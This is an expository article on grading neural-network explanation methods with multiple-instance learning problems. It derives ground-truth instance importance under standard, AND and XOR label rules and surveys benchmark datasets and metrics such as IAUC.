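# Testing explanations of neural networks with multiple-instance learning problems

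## Bags, instances and the problem of checking an explanation

A neural network is a program whose numerical parameters are learned from examples, and even its builders usually cannot tell from those parameters why it produced a given output. Explanation methods try to show why by giving each part of the input, such as a word in a review or a patch of a photograph, a number for how much it mattered to the output. A pathologist who receives a computed diagnosis, for example, will want to know which tissue to look at.

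It is hard to check whether such a ranking is right. People can compare a classifier's labels with their own, but there are usually no known correct values for importance. If a network classes a film review as negative and the review contains the phrase "what a waste of time", the word "waste" probably mattered, but nobody can say exactly how much more it mattered than "time". Two careful readers would give the words different values. An explanation may look sensible simply because it matches what the reader expected to see.

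Multiple-instance learning offers a way round this for one class of problems. In this type of machine learning, each label belongs to a collection of items, and the learner has no labels for the individual items. In some of these problems, a simple rule determines the collection's label from the types of its items, which are hidden from the learner. Anyone who knows the rule and the types can identify which items determine the label and check an explanation against them.

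### Key chains and molecules

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Each member of an office's staff carries a chain of several keys, one of which opens the locked supply room. The locksmith has to work out what shape a key must have to open that door, but cannot try any keys in it. The staff hand over their whole chains without saying which key is the right one, so the locksmith can only compare the chains and look for a shape that appears on every one.

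Dietterich and colleagues had a practical interest in drugs. Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a much larger protein, and a molecule binds well only if its shape fits a pocket in the protein. But a molecule can change shape by rotating some of its internal bonds. With n such bonds, it is expected to have on the order of 3ⁿ locally stable shapes, a fraction of which have low enough energy to matter. One or a few of these fit the pocket. The chemist learns whether the molecule is active, but not which shape was responsible. In the data they used, the activity was a musky smell, as judged by human subjects.

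The drug problem also includes inactive molecules, none of whose shapes fit. The locksmith had no equivalent, which would have been key chains from people at other businesses, without a key to the supply room. Algorithms that ignored the ambiguity about shapes did very badly on the musk task. The best algorithm tried to identify the responsible shapes and predicted 89% of the molecules correctly.

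In the now standard vocabulary, the key chain or molecule is a *bag* and each key or shape is an *instance*. Bags can differ in size, and the order of their instances does not matter. Many kinds of data fit this description. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) treated images as bags to learn a description of a person who appears in them. In medicine, a slide of stained tissue is a bag of small patches, and the diagnosis is the bag's only label.

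What links the instances to the label in all these cases is the *standard rule*. Give instance k a hidden label yₖ, equal to 1 if the instance is positive (the key opens the door) and 0 if it is not. The label Y of a bag with n instances is then

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

so that a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance. The rule is lopsided. A negative bag settles the label of every instance in it, while a positive bag settles none of them: a bag with one positive instance in a hundred has the same label as a bag with ninety-nine. The search for the instances behind a label is therefore a search within positive bags. Other label rules exist, including some in which two types of instance have to occur together, but the standard rule is the usual starting point.

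### How a network classifies a bag

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) introduced the design that most of the tests examine. The design works in three steps.

1. *Encode.* A neural network f turns each instance xₖ into a short list of numbers, hₖ. It handles the instances one at a time, so hₖ depends on xₖ and on nothing else in the bag.
2. *Pool.* A pooling operation merges all the lists into a single list z, whose length does not depend on the size of the bag. The operation has to give the same result whatever the order of the instances. Taking the mean does this, and so does taking the largest value at each position.
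3. *Classify.* A second network g turns z into the probability that the bag is positive.

Ilse and colleagues base this general method on a theorem that if a set's score does not depend on the order of its members, it can be written as g(Σ f(x)) for some suitable f and g. Training adjusts all the steps together to make the known bag labels as probable as possible, without using instance labels.

A model can also swap the last two steps, classifying every instance first and then pooling the results. This gives each instance a score, which can be used to look for key instances. But nothing in training supervises the instance classifier directly, and Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work that found its instance-level accuracy low. Pooling first tends to give better bag predictions, as it did in most of their own comparisons, but a plain mean doesn't show how much each instance contributed.

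Their answer was to replace the plain mean with a weighted one, and to let the network compute the weights:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

aₖ = exp(w · tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w · tanh(Vhⱼ))

This is *attention pooling*. The second formula is easiest to read from the inside out. V is a matrix and w a vector, and training sets both along with the rest of the network. Multiplying by V mixes the numbers in hₖ into a new list, the function tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, and the product with w reduces the list to one raw score. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over the bag makes the weights add up to 1. If three instances have raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first receives a weight of about 0.79 and the other two share the rest equally. (Ilse and colleagues also tried a "gated" variant, which multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term between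 0 and 1.)

People readily took these weights for explanations because each instance has one, none is negative, and the network has to compute them anyway. Ilse and colleagues argued that in a positive bag the high weights should ideally go to instances that are likely to be positive, so that the weights could stand in for the instance classifier that the design left out. They had doctors in mind, who would want to see the suspicious regions of a slide together with the diagnosis.

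Their evidence on this point consisted of examples. In one, the bag held 13 images of handwritten digits, a bag was positive if it contained a nine, and the trained network gave high weights to all the nines. In another, a heatmap of the weights over an image of colon tissue largely matched the patches that held epithelial cells, the cell type that made a bag positive. These examples are encouraging, but they come without a figure for how often the weights picked out the nines across all the test bags, and the formula does not guarantee that they will. A weight sets how much of hₖ goes into z, but an instance with a large weight and an encoding close to zero still adds almost nothing, and the output also depends on what g does with z.

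### The dispute over attention to words

Multiple-instance learning took attention from language processing, where the weighted average runs over the words of a text and where researchers soon questioned whether the weights explain a network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, or how steeply the output changes with the word's input values, and the change in output after deleting the word. Agreement was weak for networks with a recurrent encoder, which passes information along from word to word. On film reviews the rank correlation with gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace could also often substitute very different weights with little effect on the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights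 to zero one after another, largest first, until the network changed its decision. When they ordered the weights by gradient instead, the decision changed sooner more often than later, by a factor of at least 1.6 in every model with an encoder. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for substitute weights text by text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to do so, the alternative weights were less extreme, and on three of four datasets they were much poorer guides for a simpler word-by-word classifier than the original weights. They also argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or one faithful to how the network reached its output. Their reply weakens the argument from substitute weights but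 does not refute the weak correlations, and they themselves called the correlation experiments convincing.

Nobody in this dispute had known correct explanations to check against. Jain and Wallace expressly declined to call gradients or deletion "ground truth", so a low correlation shows that two measures disagree but not which of them is wrong. Serrano and Smith did name a gold standard, the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the decision. Finding it would require trying every subset, and each additional word doubles the number of subsets, so they compared attention with other imperfect rankings instead. Redundancy in language makes checking harder still. A question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which would be enough, so it is unclear which sentence a correct ranking should put first.

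In these studies, attention did much better when the encoder was simple. With an encoder that handled each word separately, Jain and Wallace's correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that without any encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Both pairs suspected that a recurrent encoder spreads the information from one word over the others, so that the weight at the fifth position no longer belongs to the fifth word alone. The bag network described above avoids this problem because it encodes each instance separately. Bags are therefore an easier test for attention than sentences, and a failure on them is stronger evidence against it.

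### From finding key instances to grading explanations

Researchers in multiple-instance learning had already been looking for the instances responsible for a bag's label, though not to test whether scores explained a network. *A Convex Method for Locating Regions of Interest with Multi-Instance Learning*, which treats an image as a bag of regions, starts from the complaint that many methods predicted an image's label well but few could locate the region that mattered. Liu, Wu and Zhou (2012), in *Key Instance Detection in Multi-Instance Learning*, made the search a task in its own right. They defined key instances as those that "trigger the bag labels" and proposed finding them with a voting scheme over a graph that links related instances.

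Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, repurposed the task to test interpretations of attention. They saw the lack of robust ground truths for words as the limit on the earlier dispute, so they turned to bags, where they could supply a ground truth. They trained networks with attention pooling on bag labels alone, then treated each attention weight as a prediction of whether its instance was positive and scored these predictions against the withheld instance labels. This made interpretation a binary classification problem, for which machine learning has established measures.

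The weights were judged by whether some threshold separated the positive instances from the rest, so only their ranking mattered. They were not expected to work as probabilities. In a bag of 250 instances the weights average 0.004, so a cutoff of one half would mark nearly every instance as unimportant. Judged by ranking, the weights usually favoured the positive instances, though some networks with excellent bag predictions had misleading weights.

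The other half of the idea, data made to order so that the answer is available, is as old as the field. Dietterich and colleagues had only 92 and 102 molecules in their two real datasets and feared fitting their algorithms to the accidents of so few, so they built an artificial dataset that mimicked the real ones and for which they knew the "right answer". They used it to debug learning algorithms. Using it to grade an explanation took another 25 years, and even then word travelled slowly. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022), which appeared some months after the paper by Haab and colleagues, still described the existing work on attention as subjective and knew of no quantitative study. (That is hard on Jain and Wallace, whose paper consists largely of measurements.)

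Moving from words to bags also changes what an explanation is checked against. Serrano and Smith wanted to know what the network had relied on, so the true labels did not matter, because an explanation can be faithful even when the network is wrong. The instance labels of Haab and colleagues describe the data rather than the network. Under the standard rule, a network needs only one positive instance to classify a positive bag correctly. If it relies on the clearest one and ignores the others, weights that faithfully reflect this will score lower against the instance labels.

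## Deriving importance from the label rule

An instance label gives the instance's type, such as a digit that is a nine or a key that opens the door, while an explanation score estimates how much the instance mattered. To grade the scores, the benchmark's designer has to turn the types into *ground-truth importance*, a value for each instance that follows from the label rule and is used only for scoring. "Important" has several meanings, which agree in some bags but not in others, so even under the standard rule it isn't always enough to count the positive instances as important and the rest as unimportant.

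### Four meanings of "important"

A label rule gives a label, 0 or 1, to any collection of instances. We write v(S) for the label of a collection S, and an empty bag has the label 0 by convention. An instance i in a bag B can then be important in at least four senses.

- *Membership.* The instance belongs to a type that the rule depends on.
- *Necessity.* Removing the instance changes the label, so v(B without i) differs from v(B).
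- *Sufficiency.* The instance alone gives the label, so v({i}) equals v(B).
- *Shapley value.* Empty the bag and put the instances back one at a time in random order, noting how much the label changes when i goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

Membership depends only on the instance, while the other three also depend on what else is in the bag. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) turned necessity and sufficiency into two explanation methods. The first removes one instance from the bag, the second keeps only one, and both use the output of a trained network. Here the label rule replaces the network.

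The Shapley value includes both of these comparisons. Adding an instance first, to an empty bag, tests sufficiency, and adding it last, to complete the bag, tests necessity. In a bag of n instances, each of these positions accounts for 1/n of the orders. In the remaining orders, the instance is added to a partly filled bag.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, list four properties that no other division has together. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares in a weighted mixture of games are the same mixture of the shares in each game. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value as a standard if these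 are the properties one wants from an explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that they are, and argue that Shapley values don't naturally suit the purposes people want explanations for.

### The standard rule

If a bag contains exactly one positive instance, that instance is important under all four meanings. Removing it changes the label from 1 to 0, and on its own it gives the label 1. Whatever order the instances are added in, the label changes when this one is added, so its Shapley value is 1. The negative instances are unimportant under all four meanings.

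Now suppose the bag contains k ≥ 2 positive instances. Removing one leaves the label at 1, because at least one other remains, so no single instance is necessary. By this test, no instance is important, even if all of them are positive. Early and colleagues warn of this weakness in their removal method. The output may not change when a key instance is removed, because other instances support the same class. Each positive instance is still sufficient for a label of 1.

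The Shapley value lies between these two verdicts. Whatever the order, the label changes exactly once, when the first positive instance goes in. Each of the k positive instances is equally likely to be the first, so

φ = 1/k for each positive instance, and φ = 0 for every other instance.

If nines are positive and a bag of 13 digits contains three of them, each nine gets 1/3 and the other ten digits get 0. Teneggi and colleagues obtained the same result for images. Their method divides an image into ever smaller parts, discards those that contribute nothing and gives the rest equal shares. They show that these shares are the exact Shapley values when an image is positive whenever any part of it contains the target.

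The general formula for Shapley values requires the label of every subset of the bag, and a bag of 250 instances has 2²⁵⁰ subsets. Knowing the label rule avoids this work, because the label depends only on how many instances of each type a subset contains.

Necessity reappears when instances are removed in groups, because the three nines together are necessary even though no single nine is. For this reason, recent work on tissue slides defines both necessity and sufficiency for sets of patches. *ReaMIL* (2026) splits a slide into a bag of evidence to keep and a bag of the remaining patches to drop, and sets separate requirements for each. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) call a set sufficient if keeping only that set barely changes a network's output, and necessary if removing it changes the output by at least a chosen amount.

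Li and Su also checked how often a slide has more than one sufficient set. They used a network with attention pooling and BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides, and counted a set as sufficient if it preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. About 73% of the validation slides had at least two sufficient sets of eight patches with no patch in common. Random sets of eight almost never did as well, so the prediction did depend on which patches the network received. These figures describe one kind of network, not the biology of the tissue, but they suggest that redundancy also occurs outside constructed bags. A small sufficient set can therefore leave out other evidence that is just as good. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this point for machine-learning models in general and recommends searching for sets that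 are both sufficient and necessary.

### The AND rule

Haab and colleagues added two rules to the standard one, each with three types of instance. Type 0 is irrelevant in both. Under the AND rule, a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one instance of type 1 and at least one of type 2. They were thinking of tumours in which two communities of cancer cells support each other's growth, making the prognosis worse when both are present. In their handwritten-digit version, type 1 is a three and type 2 is a nine.

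A three alone gives the label 0, and so does a nine alone, but together they give 1. This is an *instance interaction*, meaning that the effect of one instance on the label depends on which others are in the bag. No single instance is sufficient for the label 1, and an instance is necessary only if it is the single three or the single nine in the bag.

Haab and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values for their rules, but the argument about random orders extends to those rules. Suppose the bag contains *a* instances of type 1 and *b* of type 2, with at least one of each. A type 1 instance changes the label from 0 to 1 if it is added before all the other type 1 instances but after at least one type 2 instance.

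It goes in before the rest of its own type in 1/a of the orders. Some of these orders do not count, because no instance of type 2 is in the bag yet. In them the instance precedes all the others of both types, which happens in 1/(a+b) of all orders. Subtracting gives

φ₁ = 1/a − 1/(a+b) = b / (a(a+b))

and, by exchanging the types, φ₂ = a / (b(a+b)). The a shares of type 1 and the b shares of type 2 add up to 1, as they should.

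With one three and three nines, the three gets 3/4 and each nine gets 1/12. The three gets more because nothing can replace it, while the nines can replace one another. In general, with *a* threes and *b* nines, the ratio of a three's value to a nine's is *b*² to *a*², so a modest imbalance in numbers produces a large difference in importance.

If a bag contains two threes and two nines, each of these four digits gets an importance of 1/4. No single instance in this bag is necessary or sufficient for the label. If a network had learned the rule perfectly, scoring each instance by keeping only that instance or by removing it would therefore give zero to every digit in the bag, including the four that determine its label.

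Haab and colleagues write that their two new problems "don't have canonically defined importances". They propose marking types 1 and 2 as key in both problems, and type 0 as unimportant because its presence or absence never affects the label. For the AND rule, the key instances are the same ones that matter under the Shapley values, but they all count equally. In the bag with a single three, an explanation would get the same grade whether it ranked the three above or below the nines.

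In practice this hardly affects their AND problems. They drew types 1 and 2 with the same probability, 0.3, in bags of 250 instances, so a bag has about 75 of each. With exactly 75 of each, every key instance has a Shapley value of 1/150. With 70 of one type and 80 of the other, each instance of the rarer type would have a Shapley value about 1.3 times as large as each instance of the other. The key labels would approximate the Shapley values much less well in small or unbalanced bags.

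One also cannot infer the rule from the numbers. Two positive instances under the standard rule get 1/2 each, and so do a lone three and a lone nine under AND. Yet either instance alone would make the first bag positive, while the second bag needs both. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Symb-xMIL* to heatmaps of tissue, which highlight regions without showing how the evidence from them combines. The paper instead compares a network's behaviour with readable decision rules.

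### The XOR rule

Under the XOR ("exclusive or") rule, a bag is positive if it contains type 1 or type 2 but not both. This models a tumour in which two cell communities can develop together but weaken each other, for instance by making the tumour respond better to a drug.

Take a bag with a instances of type 1 and b of type 2 again. An instance of type 1 now has two ways to change the label. It raises the label from 0 to 1 if it goes in before all the others of both types, which happens in 1/(a+b) of the orders. It lowers the label from 1 to 0 if it is the first of its own type but a type-2 instance is already there. That is the event from the AND derivation, with probability b/(a(a+b)). The Shapley value is the difference:

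φ₁ = 1/(a+b) − b / (a(a+b)) = (a−b) / (a(a+b))

With one three and three nines, the three gets −1/2 and each nine gets +1/6. The three is usually added after a nine and cancels the positive label, so on average it counts against a positive label, while the nines count in favour. Ranking the digits from high to low would put the three below the irrelevant digits, even though it is the only digit whose removal alone would change the bag's label. Such cases are one reason to use signed scores, as *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) does with its evidence scores.

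If a equals b, every value is zero, which can be shown without the formula. A bag with both types has the label 0, as an empty bag does, so the values must sum to zero, and when the types are equally common, their values must also be equal. Yet Haab and colleagues mark both types as key, and in a bag with one three and one nine, both are also necessary, since removing either changes the label from 0 to 1. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, show that a Shapley value measures how much a feature adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random subset. Here an instance's positive and negative contributions cancel in the average, which hides both.

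Sufficiency does no better in a mixed bag, whose label is 0. A three alone gives the label 1, while an irrelevant digit alone gives 0, so the key instances fail the test and the irrelevant digits pass it. This happens because an empty bag also has the label 0, so an instance can match the bag's label without having any effect.

Which instances are necessary also depends on the definition of necessity. Li and Su require only that the output change when a set is removed. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* requires that the output fall back to its baseline, the average output when no feature is known. Suppose the baseline for a bag is the label of an empty bag. The two definitions then agree for a positive bag under the standard rule, but they disagree for the XOR bag with one three and one nine. Removing the three changes that bag's label but moves it away from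 the baseline, so the three is necessary only by Li and Su's definition.

These difficulties arise only in bags that contain both types, and such bags are negative under the XOR rule. A positive XOR bag contains only one of the types, so b is 0 and the formula gives 1/a, the same result as for the standard rule. Haab and colleagues graded attention only in positive bags, so they never graded an explanation in a bag where the interaction occurs, even though their networks had to learn the interaction to classify the bags. For a positive XOR bag, the grade shows whether the weights favour whichever relevant type is present. The AND rule tests explanations of an interaction better than XOR does, because its positive bags contain both types.

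### What the rule settles and what it leaves open

The table applies the four meanings to the key instances of some small bags.

| Bag | Instance | Relevant type | Necessary | Sufficient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, one positive | the positive | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Standard rule, k ≥ 2 positives | each positive | yes | no | yes | 1/k |
| AND, one three and three nines | the three | yes | yes | no | 3/4 |
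| AND, one three and three nines | each nine | yes | no | no | 1/12 |
| AND, two of each | each | yes | no | no | 1/4 |
| XOR, two threes only (positive) | each three | yes | no | yes | 1/2 |
| XOR, one of each (negative) | each | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| XOR, one three and three nines (negative) | the three | yes | yes | no | −1/2 |
| XOR, one three and three nines (negative) | each nine | yes | no | no | 1/6 |

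The standard rule fixes the ranking because its positive instances are interchangeable. Any measure that depends only on the rule must score them equally, and if it gives them any importance, it ranks them above the negative instances. A test that uses only the ranking of the scores gives the same result whether each positive instance scores 1 or 1/k. The "presence" rule in *mil-benchmarks* (Grahn, 2021) works the same way, with an image from either of two classes making a bag positive. Grahn suggests, for future work, a rule that requires a minimum number of positive instances. By the same argument about orders, each positive instance in a positive bag would also score 1/k under that rule.

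An AND rule determines which instances matter in a positive bag but not how much each one matters. The same is true of Grahn's "outfit" rules for pictures of clothes, the simpler of which makes a bag positive if it contains a top, trousers and shoes. In a bag with one pair of trousers, two tops and two pairs of shoes, the trousers have a Shapley value of 8/15 and each of the other items has 7/60. Under this rule, a designer can either call all five items key or rank the trousers first.

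Grahn's stricter version doesn't settle even which items are key. A bag satisfies the rule if it contains either a shirt or T-shirt with trousers and suitable shoes, or a dress with a handbag and suitable shoes. Suppose a bag contains the first outfit and a handbag, but no dress. Membership marks the handbag as important because the rule mentions handbags, but its Shapley value is zero because it can't contribute to this bag's label without a dress.

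For XOR, the designer has to choose what importance means before the instances of a mixed bag can be ranked. There is a good case for Haab and colleagues' choice, though they do not make it themselves. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) explain a prediction by a set of features that guarantees it whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. The equivalent for a bag is a set of instances that preserves the label no matter which other instances are removed. Any pair of a three and a nine is such a set in a mixed XOR bag, as it is in a positive AND bag. Every three and every nine belongs to at least one such pair, and no irrelevant digit belongs to any. On this view, both types are key in a mixed XOR bag, even where their Shapley values are zero.

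Marques-Silva and Huang present such disagreements as a fault in Shapley values, which can rank a feature with no bearing on a prediction above one that matters. Under the three rules of Haab and colleagues, an irrelevant instance always has a Shapley value of zero, because adding it to part of the bag never changes that part's label. But a key instance can also have a value of zero or less, so part of their criticism still applies. Using Shapley values as the ground truth for mixed XOR bags would penalise an explanation for identifying the instances that together make the bag negative.

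Grahn's "absence" rule is the most awkward, since it makes a bag positive if it contains no instance of certain classes. No instance therefore makes the bag positive, and the Shapley values of its instances depend on the label of an empty bag. The absence rule itself labels an empty bag positive, so every instance of a positive bag gets 0. Teneggi and colleagues instead set the empty bag's label to 0 by convention. Adding any first instance then changes the label from 0 to 1, so each of the n instances gets 1/n. Only negative bags have a natural answer under the absence rule, with each of the k forbidden instances getting −1/k.

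## Building the bags and scoring the explanation

To turn a label rule into a test, a designer needs bags in which the type of every instance is known, and a metric that turns an explanation's list of scores into one grade. Both choices affect the grade. An explanation may get a low grade only because the instance types look alike, and the same list of scores can get 0.61 on one metric and 0.875 on another.

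### Nine problems with 250 instances a bag

Haab and colleagues built bags from three kinds of data and applied the standard, AND and XOR rules to each, which makes nine problems.

In the simplest kind of data, each instance is a list of four random numbers. Each number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and only the means differ between types: (0, 0, 0, 0) for type 0, (1, 1, 1, 1) for type 1 and (−1, 1, 1, 1) for type 2. Because the designers chose these distributions, one can calculate the best expected score for any explanation.

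The second kind consists of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. Threes are again type 1 and nines type 2, except under the standard rule, where only threes are relevant.

The third kind consists of cells from breast cancer tumours. Each cell comes with 27 measurements from mass cytometry, which measures the amounts of many proteins in single cells. The biologists who published the data had sorted the cells into nine groups, seven of luminal cells and two of basal cells, called B1 and B2. Basal cells are a sign of more dangerous tumours, and B2 is strongly associated with the triple-negative form, which lacks the three receptors that common drugs target. Haab and colleagues made luminal cells type 0, B2 cells type 1 and B1 cells type 2. Their bags are random mixtures of cells rather than samples from real patients, so the bag labels follow the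 rule exactly. The cell types are less certain than the digit types because they come from the earlier study's grouping.

They drew the type of each instance in a bag at random. For the standard rule, positive and negative instances were equally likely. For AND and XOR, types 1 and 2 each had a probability of 0.3, and type 0 had a probability of 0.4. If the draws are independent, these rates almost never produce one of the two classes. A standard bag is negative only if all 250 instances are negative, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. An AND bag is negative only if type 1 or type 2 is missing, which has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁹. Nearly every XOR bag would contain both types and so be negative.

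Haab and colleagues do not say how they obtained the missing bags. The obvious method is to choose the label first and then draw only from the types it allows. Under AND, if the negative bags never contain type 1 or type 2, a network can classify every bag by detecting type 1 alone, as in a standard problem. To make a network learn the AND rule, the designer has to include some negative bags that contain type 1 without type 2 and others that contain type 2 without type 1. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to decide which negative bags to include, and the decision could change which instances a network should attend to. Haab and colleagues report that their results held at other rates and bag sizes, except when the bags were very small or one type was extremely rare.

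### Bags made from image collections

Grahn's mil-benchmarks avoids the missing-class problem by labelling bags only after building them. The algorithm shuffles a collection of images, cuts the sequence into bags of three to seven images, and then labels each bag by the rule. The images come from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. There are 86 datasets: 30 for the standard rule, so that every class serves once as the positive one, 27 each for the presence and absence rules, and two for the outfit rules.

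Because the bags are short, both labels occur often. About 40% of the bags are positive under the standard rule, 65% under presence, 35% under absence and 25% under the outfit rules. Under the outfit rules, a network can therefore be right about 75% of the time by calling every bag negative. Some of the networks that Grahn trained did this, so an explanation method applied to them has nothing to find.

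Grahn used the sets only to compare bag predictions. But the algorithm records each bag as a list of image indices, so anyone can look up each image's class and grade explanations too. The short bags are well suited to this because, with ten equally common classes, about 79% of the positive ones under the standard rule contain exactly one positive image, and all four meanings of "important" agree in those bags.

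Early and colleagues designed four-class MNIST-Bags to study bags with more than two possible labels. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains an eight but no nine, class 2 if it contains a nine but no eight, class 3 if it contains both, and class 0 if it contains neither. Each bag holds about 30 images, with slight variation. The dataset has 2,500 bags for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing, with the four classes in equal proportions. No image appears in both the training and the test bags.

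This set covers every combination of the two relevant digits, so a network must look for both to classify every bag correctly. Each digit's importance also depends on the class. An eight supports classes 1 and 3 and counts against classes 0 and 2. In a bag with an eight and a nine, both digits support class 3, but the nine is evidence against class 1 and the eight is evidence against class 2. An explanation that gives each instance one number for all classes can't show this.

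### Bags with annotated instances

In two other datasets that Early and colleagues used, the bags occur naturally. One of them, SIVAL, has 60 photographs of each of 25 objects, such as an apple or a drinks can, in different surroundings. Each photograph is a bag of about 30 segments, and each segment is a list of 30 numbers that describe features such as its colour and texture. Annotations mark each segment as object or background. Early and colleagues picked 12 objects as positive classes and combined photographs of the other 13 into a single negative class. No photograph contains two of the positive objects, so once a method has found the key segments, it is clear which class they support.

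The standard rule fits these photographs less well than it fits digits. A single segment of a can may be only a patch of red, and Early and colleagues suggest that a network may need several segments to recognise an object. The annotations show where the object is, but not whether any one segment is enough to recognise it.

The colorectal cancer set (CRC) has 100 microscope images of tissue, half of them positive because they contain at least one epithelial nucleus. Ilse and colleagues cut their patches around the marked nuclei. Early and colleagues instead laid a regular grid over each image, since new images come without marks, and discarded the nearly blank patches. This left an average of 264 patches per image, many with no marked nucleus, which made the problem harder. They tested on a fifth of the images. Because that was only about 20, they repeated the training ten times and averaged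 the results.

Two features of CRC complicate the grading. First, the annotators did not mark every nucleus. Early and colleagues therefore score only the labeled patches, so pointing to an unmarked epithelial nucleus does not affect an explanation's score. Second, under the standard rule, removing a patch with a non-epithelial nucleus from a negative image could never change the label. This is the same difficulty as with the absence rule. They resolved it by membership, counting a non-epithelial nucleus as evidence that the tissue is not epithelial, and so as support for the negative class.

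### What makes a bag hard

The *witness rate* is the share of instances in a bag that are key instances. A network has to find the key instances to get the label right when this rate is low, but may not have to when it is high.

The Gaussian bags of Haab and colleagues are an extreme example, because a network can classify them almost perfectly with weights that contain no information about which instances are positive. Suppose the network gives all 250 instances the same weight, and we measure their average along the line from the mean of type 0 to the mean of type 1. Negative bags average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and positive bags in which half the instances are positive average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The two groups hardly ever overlap, so training on bag labels does little to make the weights more informative.

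With only one positive instance in the bag, the average would shift by 0.008, too little for equal weights to be useful. Looking for the most extreme instance wouldn't help much either, because a positive instance lies at 2 on average, while the largest of the 249 others typically reaches about 2.8.

The effect of bag size depends on whether the number of key instances grows too. If the witness rate stays the same, a larger bag contains more key instances and its average is more precise, so the label is easier to predict. If the number of key instances stays the same, a larger bag only adds distractions. *Multiple Instance Verification* (Xu, Frank and Holmes, 2023) reports an example of the second case. Each bag contains images of one digit by various writers, and is positive if it includes an image by the person who wrote a separate query image. When the average bag size was raised from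 10 to 50, the number of key images stayed at around three, so the witness rate fell from 29% to 7%, and all the networks did worse.

The same experiment shows the effect of overlap between types. A common image network recognises MNIST digits with over 95% accuracy, but none of the networks that Xu and colleagues trained reached 70% at matching writers. Although both tasks use the same sort of image, two people's sevens look much more alike than a seven and a two.

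| Bags | Instances per bag | Witness rate | Source of the instance types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haab and colleagues, standard rule | 250 | 50% in positive bags | chosen distribution, digit or cell group |
| mil-benchmarks, standard rule | 3 to 7 | about 25% in positive bags | image class |
| Four-class MNIST-Bags | about 30 | 8% | digit |
| SIVAL | about 30 | 15% | annotated segments |
| CRC | 264 on average | 27% | annotated nuclei, incomplete |
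| Xu and colleagues, handwriting | 10, 20 or 50 on average | 29%, 19% or 7% | writer |

(The 25% for mil-benchmarks is not a published figure. It follows from the bag sizes and the ten equally common classes.)

For the Gaussian data, the overlap sets an exact ceiling on the grade. The main metric of Haab and colleagues is the *IAUC*, the probability that a random key instance gets a higher explanation score than a random other instance. Under the standard rule, the two means are 2 standard deviations apart, because √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. The best possible score for an instance is the sum of its four numbers, since the larger the sum, the more likely it is that the instance is positive. The sum has a variance of 4 for both types, with a mean of 4 for a positive instance and 0 for a negative one. The difference between a random positive sum and a random negative sum therefore has a mean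 of 4 and a variance of 8, and

best expected IAUC = P(difference > 0) = Φ(4/√8) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Even someone who knew the distributions exactly would put the wrong instance first in about 8% of pairs. This ceiling does not depend on the bag size or the witness rate.

A similar calculation for the AND rule, with equal numbers of types 1 and 2, gives a ceiling of about 0.90. Only the first number distinguishes type 1 from type 2, yet a scorer that ignores it and adds up the other three has an expected IAUC of 0.89. A high IAUC on this problem is therefore no evidence that an explanation distinguishes the two interacting types.

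For images, one can only estimate the overlap. Grahn trained a small network on single images with their class labels. Its F1 score, which can be at most 1, was 0.99 on MNIST, 0.92 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.72 on CIFAR-10. An explanation on MNIST could therefore get a nearly perfect score, so an IAUC of 0.75 is further from the best possible result on MNIST than on the Gaussian data.

### Turning scores into a grade

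A positive bag with six instances is enough to compare the metrics. Suppose the first and third are the key instances, and an explanation method gives the six instances scores of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, in that order.

The IAUC compares the score of each key instance with that of each non-key instance, which makes eight pairs here. The first instance scores higher than all four non-key instances, while the third scores higher than three of them and lower than the one with 0.25. The key instance scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the IAUC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie counts as half a pair, so a method that gives all instances the same score gets 0.5. The name comes from the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the same quantity for classifiers in general. The IAUC is undefined for a bag without key instances, because there are no pairs to compare.

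Xu and colleagues calculate this figure separately for each positive bag and then average over the bags. Pooling all the bags' instances instead would put attention weights at a disadvantage when bags differ in size. The weights in each bag sum to 1, so a weight of 0.1 is low in a bag of five and very high in a bag of 250.

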